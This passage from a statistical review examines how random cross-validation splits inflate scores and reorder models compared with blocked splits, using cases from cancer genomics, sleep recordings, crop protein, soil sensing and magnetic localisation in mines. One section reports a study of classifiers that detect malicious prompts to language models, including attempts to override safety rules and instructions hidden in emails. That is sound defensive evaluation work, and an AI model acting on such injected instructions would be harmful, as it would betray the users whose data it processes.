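| Processing date | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Age group | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Institution | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The batch number alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.72 in random folds, because some batches contained a larger share of cancer samples than others. When whole batches were held out, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, because the test batches' numbers never appeared in the training data.

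The DNA classifier, however, lost only 0.01 when Wan and colleagues held out whole batches, and 0.02 when they grouped the folds by date. The classifier seems to have relied little on the batches, even though they could have revealed the label. A strong link between block and label is therefore a reason to run a blocked split, but it doesn't by itself show that the random-split score is wrong.

The drop to 0.83 in the institution test is harder to interpret because balancing the institutions cut the average training set from 654 samples to 264. Institution was the best single predictor, so the classifier may well have relied on differences in how the institutions collected and handled samples. But the smaller training set explains at least part of the drop, since the classifier detected fewer cancers when Wan and colleagues retrained it on fewer samples in ordinary random folds.

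They also chose the classifier by its performance in random folds, then used only that classifier in all the other folds. Their results show how much its score changed, but not whether a rejected classifier would have done better on new batches.

#### Malicious prompts

Whole datasets can also act as blocks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the detection of malicious prompts to language models. These include requests for help with a crime, attempts to get the model to ignore its safety rules, and instructions hidden in an email that the model has to process. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a logistic regression on the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

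With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, and on those the AUC was 0.997. Fomin then merged two very similar datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn, and the AUC fell to 0.912. The AUC had been higher on the official test sets because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

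Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models:

| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | AUC with whole datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Llama ranks last of the four in cross-validation but second when whole datasets are held out. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows, from 0.003 to 0.091. The held-out scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin used held-out accuracy to choose which layer of each language model to take the activations from.

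These data meet both conditions for a model to infer the label from the block. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven datasets is enough to classify its prompts. The datasets are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. For that result, Fomin had converted the activations into a larger set of more interpretable features. On the raw activations, which produced the AUCs above, the accuracy was 89.1%.

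The gap also appears in datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so it is not just an artefact of single-class datasets, which might not occur in practice. Fomin checked five mixed datasets and found an average gap of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out a sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Including it would have raised the average to 41.1 points.

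The gap therefore also occurs in datasets that contain both classes. When half of a dataset's prompts are malicious, knowing that a prompt came from that dataset does not help predict its class. Leaving the dataset out of training must have deprived the classifier of other information, such as the wording or layout that its malicious prompts shared.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from such shortcuts. A held-out dataset may contain kinds of attack that none of the others do, and these would be hard to detect even for a classifier that ignored each dataset's style. Fomin identified 14 features whose weights depended heavily on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

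In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to detect attacks, so it is difficult to remove the dataset information without losing information about attacks.

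Holding out a dataset did not remove all duplicates either, because about 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets. A blocked split removes only near-duplicates within the same block, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger than Fomin measured.

A study of sleep recordings gives more direct evidence that classifiers were using properties of the block. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) re-ran several published methods with and without a processing step that removed differences between recording systems. In two of the methods, this step lowered the score when segments from the same patient could fall on both sides of the split, but changed it little when whole patients were held out. Differences between recording systems had therefore helped these two methods only on patients who also appeared in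 the training data.

In the same study, most of the drop in score for two other methods came from changing how the data were split. These methods scored 0.986 and 0.991 when segments were divided without regard to patient. When whole patients were held out, scores across the methods in the study ranged from 0.190 to 0.342, even on the patients and task used in the original publications.

### Memorised block averages

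A model can also benefit from familiar blocks when it predicts a number and no two records are alike. Suppose wheat from one farm always has 0.5 points more protein than would be expected from its spectra, because of the variety the farmer grows. If the farm's samples share a recognisable spectral feature, a flexible model can learn to add 0.5 points whenever that feature appears.

A flexible model that can recognise the farm predicts better in a random split, because the test samples come from farms whose deviations it has already learned. A new farm has its own deviation, which no training sample reveals. The model may then add the deviation of the familiar farm that looks most similar, which can be worse than adding none. A simpler model that cannot distinguish farms makes larger errors on familiar ones, but its errors need not grow on new ones. The random split therefore favours the flexible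 model even if the simpler one would do better in use.

With yes-or-no labels, a block's average is its share of positive cases. In the extreme case, such as a dataset that contains only malicious prompts, that share is 100%, and a model can label every case correctly just by recognising the block. Memorising block averages is a milder and more general version of the same problem, and it can occur wherever the typical outcome differs between blocks.

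Subramanian used walking data to test whether training on a person's data reduces error on that person even when the training and test data do not overlap. For 54 people with at least two recordings, Subramanian tested the models on one recording and either included another recording of the same person in the training data or excluded that person altogether. Including the other recording reduced the recurrent network's error from 0.218 to 0.156. It also reduced the errors of the transformer, the plain network and even the ridge regression, a linear model, by 0.023 to 0.025.

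The models were predicting a waveform, so they may have learned each person's characteristic way of walking rather than a single average, but this is less certain. Subramanian also tested whether the networks' internal representations identified people, by finding the most similar window from a different recording. For the recurrent network, that window came from the same person 21% of the time, against less than 1% expected by chance. However, the result was not statistically significant when Subramanian counted each person once instead of each window. The method that repeats the last observed value also matched people 14% of the time but had gained nothing from the random split, so a method can identify people without benefiting from it.

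*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure the benefit. It trains 200 models of the same type and includes each patient's past records in the training data of a random half of them. For each record $j$, it then calculates $\delta_j$, the share of models that classify the record correctly among those trained on the patient's history, minus the same share among the rest. The average of $\delta_j$ over all $N$ records is

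$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\delta_j$$

If training on a patient's records makes no difference, $T$ should be close to zero. Patients are assigned to the models' training sets at random, so differences between patients cannot explain a large value. Comparing a random split with a blocked one lacks this advantage, because the two splits also test the models on different records.

### Leakage through preprocessing

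Preprocessing the data before splitting it can also inflate a score. Analysts often rescale the inputs, compress them or fill in missing values before fitting a model. If they base these steps on the whole table, the test records influence the training data. This is called preprocessing leakage, and it is a mistake under any split. Analysts can avoid it by splitting the data first and basing every preprocessing step on the training records alone.

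That remedy doesn't remove familiar blocks, because a random split with flawless preprocessing still puts samples from the same lot in both the training and test sets. The resulting score can still be right for some users. Alice searches for fraud in the same pool of transactions that she trains on, so she will benefit from familiar customers in use just as she did in testing. Preprocessing leakage would not help her in the same way.

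Correa, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Overfitting due to data leakage in soil sensor calibration*, studied this problem with 159 soil samples from one field in Germany. They used random folds throughout, so their comparisons concern only preprocessing. A sensor pulled through the soil recorded 18,906 near-infrared spectra, but rarely at the exact sampling points, so they estimated the spectrum at each point by kriging, which takes a weighted average of nearby measurements. If kriging comes before the split, the spectra of a training point and a test point can be averages of the same measurements.

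The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the laboratory values that the model accounts for.

| Soil property | Kriging before the split | Kriging within each fold |
|---|---|---|
| pH | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Organic carbon | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Nitrogen | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Only pH shows a large difference, and its size is uncertain. The standard deviation of the pH scores across folds was 0.14 with kriging before the split and 0.19 with kriging within each fold. Kriging within a fold also uses fewer measurements, which could lower accuracy even if there were no leakage to remove.

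Leakage can also lead to a worse model. In a third version, Correa and colleagues separated the training and test data properly but used one round of kriging for all the inner folds in tuning. The $R^2$ for pH fell to 0.46. They attribute the drop to the tuning, which produced settings that suited the leaky inner folds but worked poorly on unseen samples.

Correa and colleagues' other experiment is less convincing. It used principal component analysis, which compresses a spectrum into a few weighted sums. With 15 components, applying it before the split gave an $R^2$ of 0.91 for nitrogen, while applying it within each fold gave −0.34, which is worse than always predicting the average. They attribute the higher figure to leakage. But when they also tuned the number of components, the leak-free version reached 0.94, so a model did not need leakage to score well on these data.

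Roth's experiments suggest that this kind of leakage usually matters little. Scaling, compressing or encoding the full table before splitting it inflated the AUC by no more than 0.005 on average. Kriging is more serious because it directly mixes the measurements of neighbouring points. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth also found that random splits overstated the AUC by an average of 0.023 compared with splits by time, so an analyst who checks only the preprocessing may miss the larger problem.

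### Satellite patches with little inflation

Random splits cause almost no inflation in scores on some data that have blocks. Kashyap and Wasu (2026), in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, trained a random forest to detect changes between two satellite images of the same place. They used 2,048 small patches, 16 from each of 128 larger scenes, and counted a patch as changed if more than 2% of its pixels had changed. They compared random splits of the patches with splits that kept each scene whole.

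Over 30 runs, the average AUC was 0.913 for random splits and 0.903 for splits by scene. The random split scored higher in 20 of the runs, and the difference per run averaged 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.022. All the runs reused the same 2,048 patches, so they are not 30 independent tests, and Kashyap and Wasu did not calculate a significance level. Random splits probably have an advantage, but only a small one.

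The task's design probably explains why. Sixteen patches of this size are just enough to cover one scene, so they don't have to overlap, unlike the windows of a sensor stream. The classifier also mainly used the difference between the two images' features, which should remove much of what is distinctive about a scene, such as its vegetation or street pattern.

Knowing the scene also seems to help little in predicting the label. Kashyap and Wasu give the number of changed patches in the test set for five of the splits by scene, and it ranged from 202 to 229 out of 624. The count would vary about this much if the changed patches were scattered over the scenes at random. If some scenes had consisted mostly of changed patches and others of unchanged ones, it would have varied much more between splits.

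Kashyap and Wasu ran only the random forest under both splits, so the gap could be larger for other models. Even a difference of 0.010 is enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

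## Why a change of split can reverse a ranking

A random split can make every model look too good and still rank the best one first. The ranking can reverse only if the split lowers some models' estimated errors more than others'.

Suppose model A has a lower error than model B on a random split. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be their random-split errors, and $G_A$ and $G_B$ their optimism gaps. Their errors on new blocks are $E_A + G_A$ and $E_B + G_B$, so B overtakes A when

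$$G_A - G_B > E_B - E_A$$

Suppose model A scores higher than model B on a random split. The ranking reverses on a blocked split if A's score drops more than B's and the difference between the two drops is larger than A's original lead. With a lead of 0.05, A stays ahead if its score drops by 0.60 and B's by 0.58, because the drops differ by only 0.02. A falls behind if its score drops by 0.10 and B's by 0.02, because the difference is 0.08. The size of the drops alone therefore doesn't determine whether the random split ranked the models correctly.

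Random error in the scores can cancel in the same way. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), choosing between models depends mainly on correctly ranking those close to the best one. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, gives an example with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,600 records each. A random forest predicted better than boosted trees, but the cross-validation errors varied so much between datasets that the two methods' error distributions looked almost the same. But within each dataset, the two errors rose and fell together, and the forest's was consistently lower. Wager's records were independent and came from a single distribution. When the data have blocks, part of the error may not be shared between the models.

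### A model with block offsets

A simple model shows when this unshared error is large enough to change the order. Let the outcome for record $i$ in block $j$ be

$$y_{ij} = s(x_{ij}) + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $s(x_{ij})$ is the signal, the part of the outcome that depends on the inputs in the same way in every block. The offset $b_j$ is common to all records in block $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The offsets have mean zero and variance $T$, and the noise has variance $N$. For the mill, the signal is the protein content implied by the spectrum, the offset is the season's deviation from it, and the noise is laboratory error.

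A rigid model, such as a simple linear regression, approximates the signal with a mean squared error of $R$. It ignores the blocks, so it misses the whole offset whether or not the block was in the training data. If the three sources of error are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up to $R+T+N$ under both splits.

A flexible model approximates the signal with error $F$ and also learns a share $q$ of each training block's offset. On a familiar block, an error of $(1-q)b_j$ remains, which adds $(1-q)^2T$ to the score. On a new block, the model adds $q b_k$, the share it learned of some unrelated training block $k$'s offset. The remaining error is $b_j - q b_k$, which has variance $(1+q^2)T$.

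| Model | Random split | New blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | $R+T+N$ | $R+T+N$ |
| Flexible | $F+(1-q)^2T+N$ | $F+(1+q^2)T+N$ |

The noise appears in every cell, so it has no effect on the order. The flexible model leads on the random split whenever $R-F > -q(2-q)T$, which is always true if it approximates the signal at least as well as the rigid model. On new blocks it falls behind when

$$R - F < q^2T$$

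The left side is the flexible model's real advantage, its better approximation of the signal. The right side is the error caused by adding the wrong offset.

Take $N=1$, $R=0.30$, $F=0.10$ and $q=0.7$. The flexible model's real advantage is 0.20. The table gives the errors for two values of $T$.

| Offset variance | Model | Random split | New blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=1$ | Rigid | 2.30 | 2.30 |
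| $T=1$ | Flexible | 1.19 | 2.59 |
| $T=0.25$ | Rigid | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| $T=0.25$ | Flexible | 1.12 | 1.47 |

With $T=1$, the wrong offset adds 0.49 to the flexible model's error on new blocks, and the ranking reverses. With $T=0.25$, it adds 0.12 and the flexible model stays ahead. The random split still exaggerates its lead, which is 0.43 on familiar blocks and 0.08 on new ones. The ranking on new blocks changes at $T = 0.20/0.49 \approx 0.41$.

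The flexible model's optimism gap is $(1+q^2)T-(1-q)^2T = 2qT$. This gap is proportional to $q$, but the penalty that determines the ranking grows with $q^2$. With $T=1$, a model that learns only 30% of each offset has a gap of 0.60 but a penalty of only 0.09, and it should still rank first even though its score is badly inflated.

### The gap as a covariance

*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) derives the same gap in a more general form, for squared error when the model is used on cases from new, independent blocks. Cross-validation then understates the error by twice the average covariance between the prediction and the outcome, with the inputs held fixed. In the block-offset model, this covariance is $qT$, so the gap is $2qT$. The formula requires the predictions to vary as much on new blocks as they do in cross-validation. This holds when the model adds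 another block's offset.

Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended the result to any type of model and many other losses. For yes-or-no predictions coded as 1 and 0, the gap in the error rate is again twice a covariance. A classifier's score is therefore inflated to the extent that its predictions follow the peculiarities of blocks it saw in training.

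Rabinowicz and Rosset also tested how the gap affects the choice of model. They simulated data in large blocks, each divided into smaller ones, and the task was to predict records from new small blocks within large blocks that were in the training data. They fitted eight versions of a regression, each with one more input than the last, and checked how often cross-validation picked the version with the lowest true error.

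Linear mixed models estimate the block offsets and use them in predictions. With these models, ordinary cross-validation picked the best version less often than a score corrected for the gap. Regressions fitted by generalised least squares allow for correlation within blocks but don't add offsets to the predictions. With these regressions, ordinary cross-validation was still too optimistic, but it chose as well as the corrected score did.

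Their analysis of retail data shows that a linear model can also learn offsets. They used all the Black Friday purchases of 100 customers to predict the amount of a new customer's purchase. The smallest of their three linear models used only the product category. The next added the customer's age, gender and marital status, and the largest also included occupation, type of city and years lived there. The smallest model was best on purchases by 900 other customers, averaged over 50 repetitions. It also had the best corrected score, but not the best ordinary cross-validation score.

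All the added inputs describe the customer rather than the purchase. With only 100 customers, a combination of these inputs can nearly identify a person, so the larger models probably learned some customers' average spending. All three models were linear, so the difference came from the inputs. So in the block-offset model, $q$ depends on how well the inputs identify the block as well as on the type of model.

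### Which assumptions are fragile

Some of the assumptions hardly affect the ranking. For example, if every new block is higher than the old ones by an amount $D$, both models' errors increase by $D^2$, so the difference between them stays the same.

The weakest assumption is that the flexible model adds the full offset of one unrelated block. Only this assumption changes in the next table, with $T=1$ and the other values as before. The rigid model's error is 2.30 throughout.

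| What the flexible model adds on a new block | Its error | Does the order reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of one unrelated block | 2.59 | Yes |
| Average offset of two unrelated blocks | 2.35 | Yes |
| Average offset of three unrelated blocks | 2.26 | No |
| Offset of one block that has a correlation of 0.3 with the new one | 2.17 | No |
| No offset | 2.10 | No |

Averaging over $m$ unrelated blocks divides the extra error by $m$, so a model that blends several training blocks is safer than one that relies only on the closest block. Mild correlation between blocks also helps. In this example, anything above about 0.21 keeps the flexible model ahead.

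Yuval and Rosset explain that a mixed model usually sets a new block's effect to zero, because the training data contain no information about it, so the model adds no offset there. A mixed model that approximates the signal better than the rigid model therefore still ranks above it on new blocks, even though the random split overstates its performance. *Weighted Sum-of-Trees Model for Clustered Data* (2026) describes an alternative that fits one decision tree to each training block and predicts a new block with a weighted combination of the trees. This alternative resembles the middle rows of the table.

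A rigid model's error probably also differs between the two splits. Rabinowicz and Rosset point out that the offsets in the training data influence the coefficients of an ordinary regression, so its random-split score is somewhat inflated too. In Subramanian's walking data, even ridge regression predicted better when it had trained on another recording of the same person. If the rigid model also has a gap between its scores on the two splits, the difference between the two models' gaps is smaller, which makes a reversal less likely.

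Finally, the approximation errors $R$ and $F$ may change on new blocks. The kiwifruit network's error rose above 12 points on an unfamiliar device, a much larger problem than a borrowed offset. Such a failure makes a reversal more likely if it affects the flexible model and less likely if it affects the rigid one. The condition $R-F<q^2T$ is therefore more useful for explaining a reversal than for predicting one.

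### Rice protein over three seasons

*Year-independent prediction of rice grain protein content using machine learning* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models under random and blocked splits, and their ranking nearly reversed. The 972 observations came from 12 varieties grown in one paddy field in South Korea from 2019 to 2021, with three transplanting dates, three levels of nitrogen fertiliser and three replicate plots per treatment.

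They predicted protein from the variety, transplanting time, nitrogen and weather, but not the calendar year. The weather inputs were temperature, sunshine and solar radiation over two 20-day periods after the rice plants' heads emerged. To compare splits, they averaged each treatment's three replicates, which left about a third as many rows as the full dataset and meant that a random split couldn't put replicates of one treatment in both the training and test sets.

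Of the five models, LASSO and elastic net are linear regressions that shrink their coefficients towards zero. Nearest neighbours averages the outcomes of the most similar training records. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, while boosted trees are built one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives $R^2$, and the size-matched column is a control explained below.

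| Model | Random split | Size-matched random split | Leave-one-year-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.657 | 0.620 | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.230 |
| LASSO | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.509 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.376 |
| Elastic net | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.504 |

Boosted trees ranked first on the random split and last when a year was held out. LASSO moved from third to first, narrowly ahead of elastic net, which had been last. Eight of the ten pairs of models switched order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.6. $R^2$ depends partly on how much protein varies within the test set, which can differ between a single year and a mixture of years. Root mean square error doesn't have this problem, and it ranks the models in the same order as $R^2$ under each split.

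#### The size-matched control

Leave-one-year-out validation removes a year from the training data and also leaves fewer records to train on than an ordinary random split does. Flexible models often need more data, so the smaller training set alone might have changed the ranking.

To separate the two effects, Jung and colleagues ran another random split with test sets the same size as each held-out year, so the models trained on as many records as in leave-one-year-out, but from all three years. The fall in $R^2$ from the first column of the table to the second is the effect of training on fewer records, and the fall from the second to the third is the effect of holding out the year.

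For boosted trees, the smaller training set lowered $R^2$ by 0.037, and holding out the year lowered it by a further 0.469. For LASSO, the falls were 0.008 and 0.096. In all five models, the smaller training set accounts for less than a tenth of the total drop. It also accounts for little of the reordering, because only one of the eight pairs of models that switched order did so in the size-matched split, where elastic net overtook nearest neighbours. The other seven switched only when the year was held out.

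The ranking changed so much because boosted trees had only a small lead over LASSO and their error rose far more when a year was held out. In the size-matched split, the lead was about 0.009, measured by the square of the average root mean square error. Holding out a year raised this squared error by about 0.215 for boosted trees and about 0.038 for LASSO. The difference between these increases, about 0.18, was roughly 20 times the lead.

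The weather inputs may explain why the gaps differed. All the readings came from one weather service office, and the three seasons were quite different, with 651 mm of rain in 2019 and 1,443 mm in 2020. Rainfall was not an input, but temperature and radiation could have distinguished the seasons, so the trees could have learned each season's offset without being given the year.

Another of the group's experiments is consistent with this. With a year held out, linear models that used only weather had an $R^2$ near zero, and several nonlinear ones did worse than predicting the average. Adding weather to nitrogen and transplanting time did help linear models, raising $R^2$ from about 0.45–0.50 to 0.50–0.53. These results don't prove that the trees used weather to tell the seasons apart, since the trees could also have fitted a false relation between weather and protein.

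#### What three seasons cannot show

The control's training sets had as many records as the leave-one-year-out training sets, but covered all three years instead of two. The control therefore rules out a shortage of records as the main cause, but not a shortage of seasons. Two seasons provide very little information about how weather affects protein, and boosted trees might do much better with ten.

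The held-out scores also rest on only three test years, and any two of the training sets share a year. Even if LASSO and boosted trees were equally good and the years were independent, LASSO would win in all three years one time in eight by chance. Jung and colleagues warn that the results may be sensitive to individual years and call for longer series and more varied environments. The study is good evidence that using a random split can lead to choosing a poor model for these three seasons, but weaker evidence that LASSO would be the best choice in another season.

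### Do flexible models always lose more?

The rice results suggest that flexible models lose more on new blocks and therefore fall in the ranking. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025), a study of brain-computer interfaces, supports the first claim but not the second. It used recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of 74 people in three datasets. The participants did a memory task at several levels of difficulty, and the classifiers had to tell two of the levels apart using two-second windows of signal. The windows didn't overlap, so near-duplicates can't explain the results.

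Before running the comparison, the group ranked four classifiers by how much they expected each to overfit:

- **Broadband Riemannian classifier.** It compares the pattern of correlations between electrodes with the average pattern for each difficulty level, and has no settings to tune.
- **Narrowband Riemannian classifier.** It does the same in four frequency bands, after selecting eight electrodes for each band.
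- **Band-power classifier.** It selects 18 measures of signal strength and combines them linearly.
- **Spatial-filter classifier.** It learns combinations of electrodes that separate the two levels, then selects 18 of the resulting features and combines them linearly.

The last two classifiers end in a linear rule, so their flexibility comes from selecting and constructing features during training.

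The group divided each person's data into three sets recorded at different times. In the strictest test, the classifiers were trained on the first set and tested on the other two. Leave-one-block-out treated each set as a block. The other two methods were ten-fold cross-validation, one with the windows in their original order and one with them shuffled. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

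| Classifier | First set only | Leave-one-block-out | Ten-fold, in sequence | Ten-fold, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband Riemannian | 59.4 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Narrowband Riemannian | 65.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Band power | 62.5 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Spatial filter | 65.9 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 85.2 |

The gaps follow the predicted order, with accuracy rising by 4.3, 7.2, 7.9 and 15.4 points from leave-one-block-out to shuffled ten-fold. But the order of the average accuracies is the same in all four columns. The spatial-filter classifier gains the most when the test blocks also appear in training, yet it is also the most accurate on average when they don't. Its gain is 8.2 points larger than the narrowband classifier's, which reduces its lead over that classifier from 10.6 points on shuffled data to 2.4 points on held-out blocks.

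Averaging obscures a reversal on the harder task, which was to distinguish the two most difficult levels in each dataset. When the classifiers were trained only on the first set, the narrowband classifier was significantly better than the other three. In both versions of ten-fold cross-validation, the spatial-filter classifier was significantly better than the narrowband one. With leave-one-block-out validation, the four classifiers did not differ significantly.

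Training size may have contributed to this reversal, since models were trained on one third of the data in the strictest test and nine tenths in ten-fold cross-validation. Schroeder and colleagues argue that size can't explain their results, because doubling the training data from one set to two brought only small gains. That is a reasonable argument about the overall inflation, but a random split with the same amount of training data would have tested it more directly.

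Other comparisons contradict even the first half of the rule. *Ensemble machine learning method for δ18O prediction in groundwater* compared three models for predicting oxygen isotopes, leaving out either single records or whole areas. $R^2$ was lower when whole areas were left out, falling from 0.82 to 0.50 for a random forest, from 0.76 to 0.45 for LASSO and from 0.70 to 0.41 for boosted trees. The losses were large but almost equal (0.32, 0.31 and 0.29), so the order did not change. On the study's ordinary test set, LASSO scored 0.81 and boosted trees 0.80. Measured from those scores, boosted trees lost the most, so the choice of random baseline affects which model appears to lose more.

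A study of recorded walks in Tianjin, *From static supply to time-weighted path-based dynamic blue-green exposure*, found a partial reversal in model ranking. Linear regression had an $R^2$ of 0.026 with random folds and 0.029 with spatial ones, while the $R^2$ of the three tree-based models fell by at least half. Linear regression moved from last to second, ahead of two kinds of boosted trees, but the random forest stayed first with 0.051. None of these models explained much of the variation, and second and third place differed by only 0.005.

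Rigid models can also lose the most accuracy when the split changes. *Longitudinal Trends in Noncommunicable Disease Risk Factors and Premature Mortality* predicted early deaths in Saudi Arabia from 22 yearly records. When single years were left out, ordinary linear regression had an error of 0.55 percentage points and ranked third of five models. When the models trained on earlier years and predicted later ones, its error rose to 8.27 points and it ranked last. Boosted trees ranked first under both splits, with errors of 0.31 and 1.17 points.

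With so few records, this is weak evidence about the models in general, but the result has a plausible explanation. Trees tend to predict values near the range of outcomes in the training data, while a regression with ten correlated inputs can extrapolate far beyond it. The block-offset derivation assumes that the rigid model's approximation error $R$ does not grow on new years, but here it did.

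## How far rankings change in published comparisons

The order of the models nearly reversed in the rice study and stayed the same in the groundwater study, but the first compared only five models and the second only three. Comparisons that test dozens or hundreds of models with both random and blocked splits give a better idea of how well a random split predicts the order on new blocks. In those comparisons, agreement between the two rankings ranges from almost perfect to none.

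### Smartphones in a silver mine

Platte and colleagues, who measured how overlapping windows inflate a score, also ran one of the most detailed comparisons of rankings. Two people walked through an old silver mine in Germany with three smartphones in one bracket, and the group trained recurrent networks to recognise 95 locations from the magnetic field the phones recorded. Most locations are stretches of gallery about 25 metres long, counted separately for each walking direction. The group trained 112 configurations (combinations of inputs and settings) under each of three splits. One split was random, one held out a phone, and one held out both a phone and a person.

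| Test data | Median precision | Median drop from the random split | Configurations that dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 0.992 | | |
| New phone | 0.797 | 0.143 | 80% |
| New person and new phone | 0.532 | 0.413 | 94% |

Of the settings the group had varied, only the learning-rate schedule differed between the three versions of each configuration. In a check on 35 matched pairs from another mine, changing the schedule made a difference of about 0.007, far less than the drops in the table.

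The rankings changed as much as the scores did. The next table gives Spearman's rho between each pair of tests, first for all configurations and then for two subsets.

| Configurations | Random and new phone | Random and new person | New phone and new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 96, without the failed control | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.82 |
| 83 that scored above 0.95 on the random split | −0.56 | −0.65 | not reported |

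The failed control consists of 16 configurations that used only the total strength of the field, a single number at each instant. They scored near zero in every test, which put them at the bottom of all three rankings and was enough to produce a weak positive correlation. Without them, scores on the random split did not detectably predict the order on a new phone or with a new person. The last row matters most to someone choosing a model, because it covers only the 83 configurations that did well on the random split, and nobody would consider the others. Among those 83, a higher random-split score went with a lower score on new blocks.

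The two blocked tests agreed closely with each other. Some agreement is to be expected because both held out a phone. Two such tests can also agree simply because better models do better everywhere. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, removes that effect by regressing the scores on in-domain performance before correlating them. The equivalent correction for the rank correlations in the first row is

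$$\frac{0.89 - 0.33\times 0.30}{\sqrt{(1-0.33^2)(1-0.30^2)}} = 0.88$$

so general quality, as the random split measures it, explains almost none of the agreement.

#### The angle of the phone

Much of the reordering came from the inputs describing the phone's attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw). Each network received one of four descriptions of the magnetic field, with or without attitude. Platte and colleagues paired configurations that differed only in whether they included attitude. They repeated the experiment in a former uranium mine with five phones and 40 locations. The table shows the median change in precision from adding attitude to the two most informative descriptions of the field.

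| Field description | Mine | Random split | New phone | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components relative to the phone | Silver | +0.167 | −0.087 | −0.049 |
| Three components relative to the phone | Uranium | +0.010 | −0.202 | −0.174 |
| Horizontal and vertical parts | Silver | +0.215 | −0.082 | −0.100 |
| Horizontal and vertical parts | Uranium | +0.032 | −0.167 | −0.187 |

Attitude helped in every random split and hurt in every blocked one. All of these differences except the one of −0.049 remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

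People hold a phone differently and a network can learn one person's habits, which explains the loss with a new person. The loss on a new phone in the silver mine is harder to explain because the phones shared a bracket, so the held-out phone had probably recorded the same walks at the same angles as the others. Perhaps the phones' attitude readings were calibrated differently. Attitude also contains some real information about location. In the silver mine, adding it to the total field strength raised precision with a new person by 0.538, from almost zero.

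The evidence is weaker for comparisons between whole sets of inputs. The four descriptions, with and without attitude, make only eight sets. Kendall's tau between the random-split order and the new-phone order was 0.36 in the silver mine and 0.00 in the uranium mine. Between the random-split order and the new-person order, it was 0.00 and −0.29. None of these values differs significantly from zero, but with eight items tau has to reach 0.64 to be significant. If the true value were 0.5, the test would detect it only 35% of the time. Strong agreement is therefore unlikely, but moderate agreement remains possible. The two blocked orders had a tau of 0.64 with each other in one mine and 0.71 in the other, partly because total field strength came last in every test. None of the nine tests of this kind is significant after correction for multiple testing.

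#### Flaws in the logs

Platte and colleagues disclose several defects in the archived records. Two analysis files multiplied the scores of one input set by 0.8 or 0.7 without explanation. The group reversed the scaling and, for the later retest, confirmed the correction from the stored prediction tables. The logs also omit the optimiser, input scaling and random seeds, so nobody can reproduce the runs exactly.

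For the uranium mine, the logs don't record which phone or person the group held out. Each person there always carried the same phones, so a new phone could also mean a new person. One configuration from that mine scored 0.825 on a new phone in its original run, but the median of 78 repeats was 0.648. Either chance in training or an unrecorded change in the test could have caused the gap. The 112 matched configurations all come from the silver mine, so the uncertainty about who carried which phone doesn't affect them. But only two people took part there, so a third person could have produced a different ranking.

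#### Thirty-four months later

Nearly three years after the first recordings, the person whose data had been used for the new-person test walked part of the silver mine again, carrying a phone model that was not yet on sale when the networks were trained. This repeat test included only two walks and the 42 of 95 locations that were still accessible. The best set of inputs, the three field components without attitude, had a median precision of 0.422 on those locations, compared with 0.656 in the original new-person test and about 0.024 for guessing.

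The order of the inputs on the original new-person test predicted their later order well. Ranked by median, the eight input sets kept the same order in 25 of 28 pairs (tau = 0.79). The four sets that included attitude, which had ranked in the top four on the random split, came third to sixth. The order among those four means little because their medians lie within about 0.02 of each other. With one of them, 41% of predictions also fell in places that were no longer accessible, an error that this score does not count.

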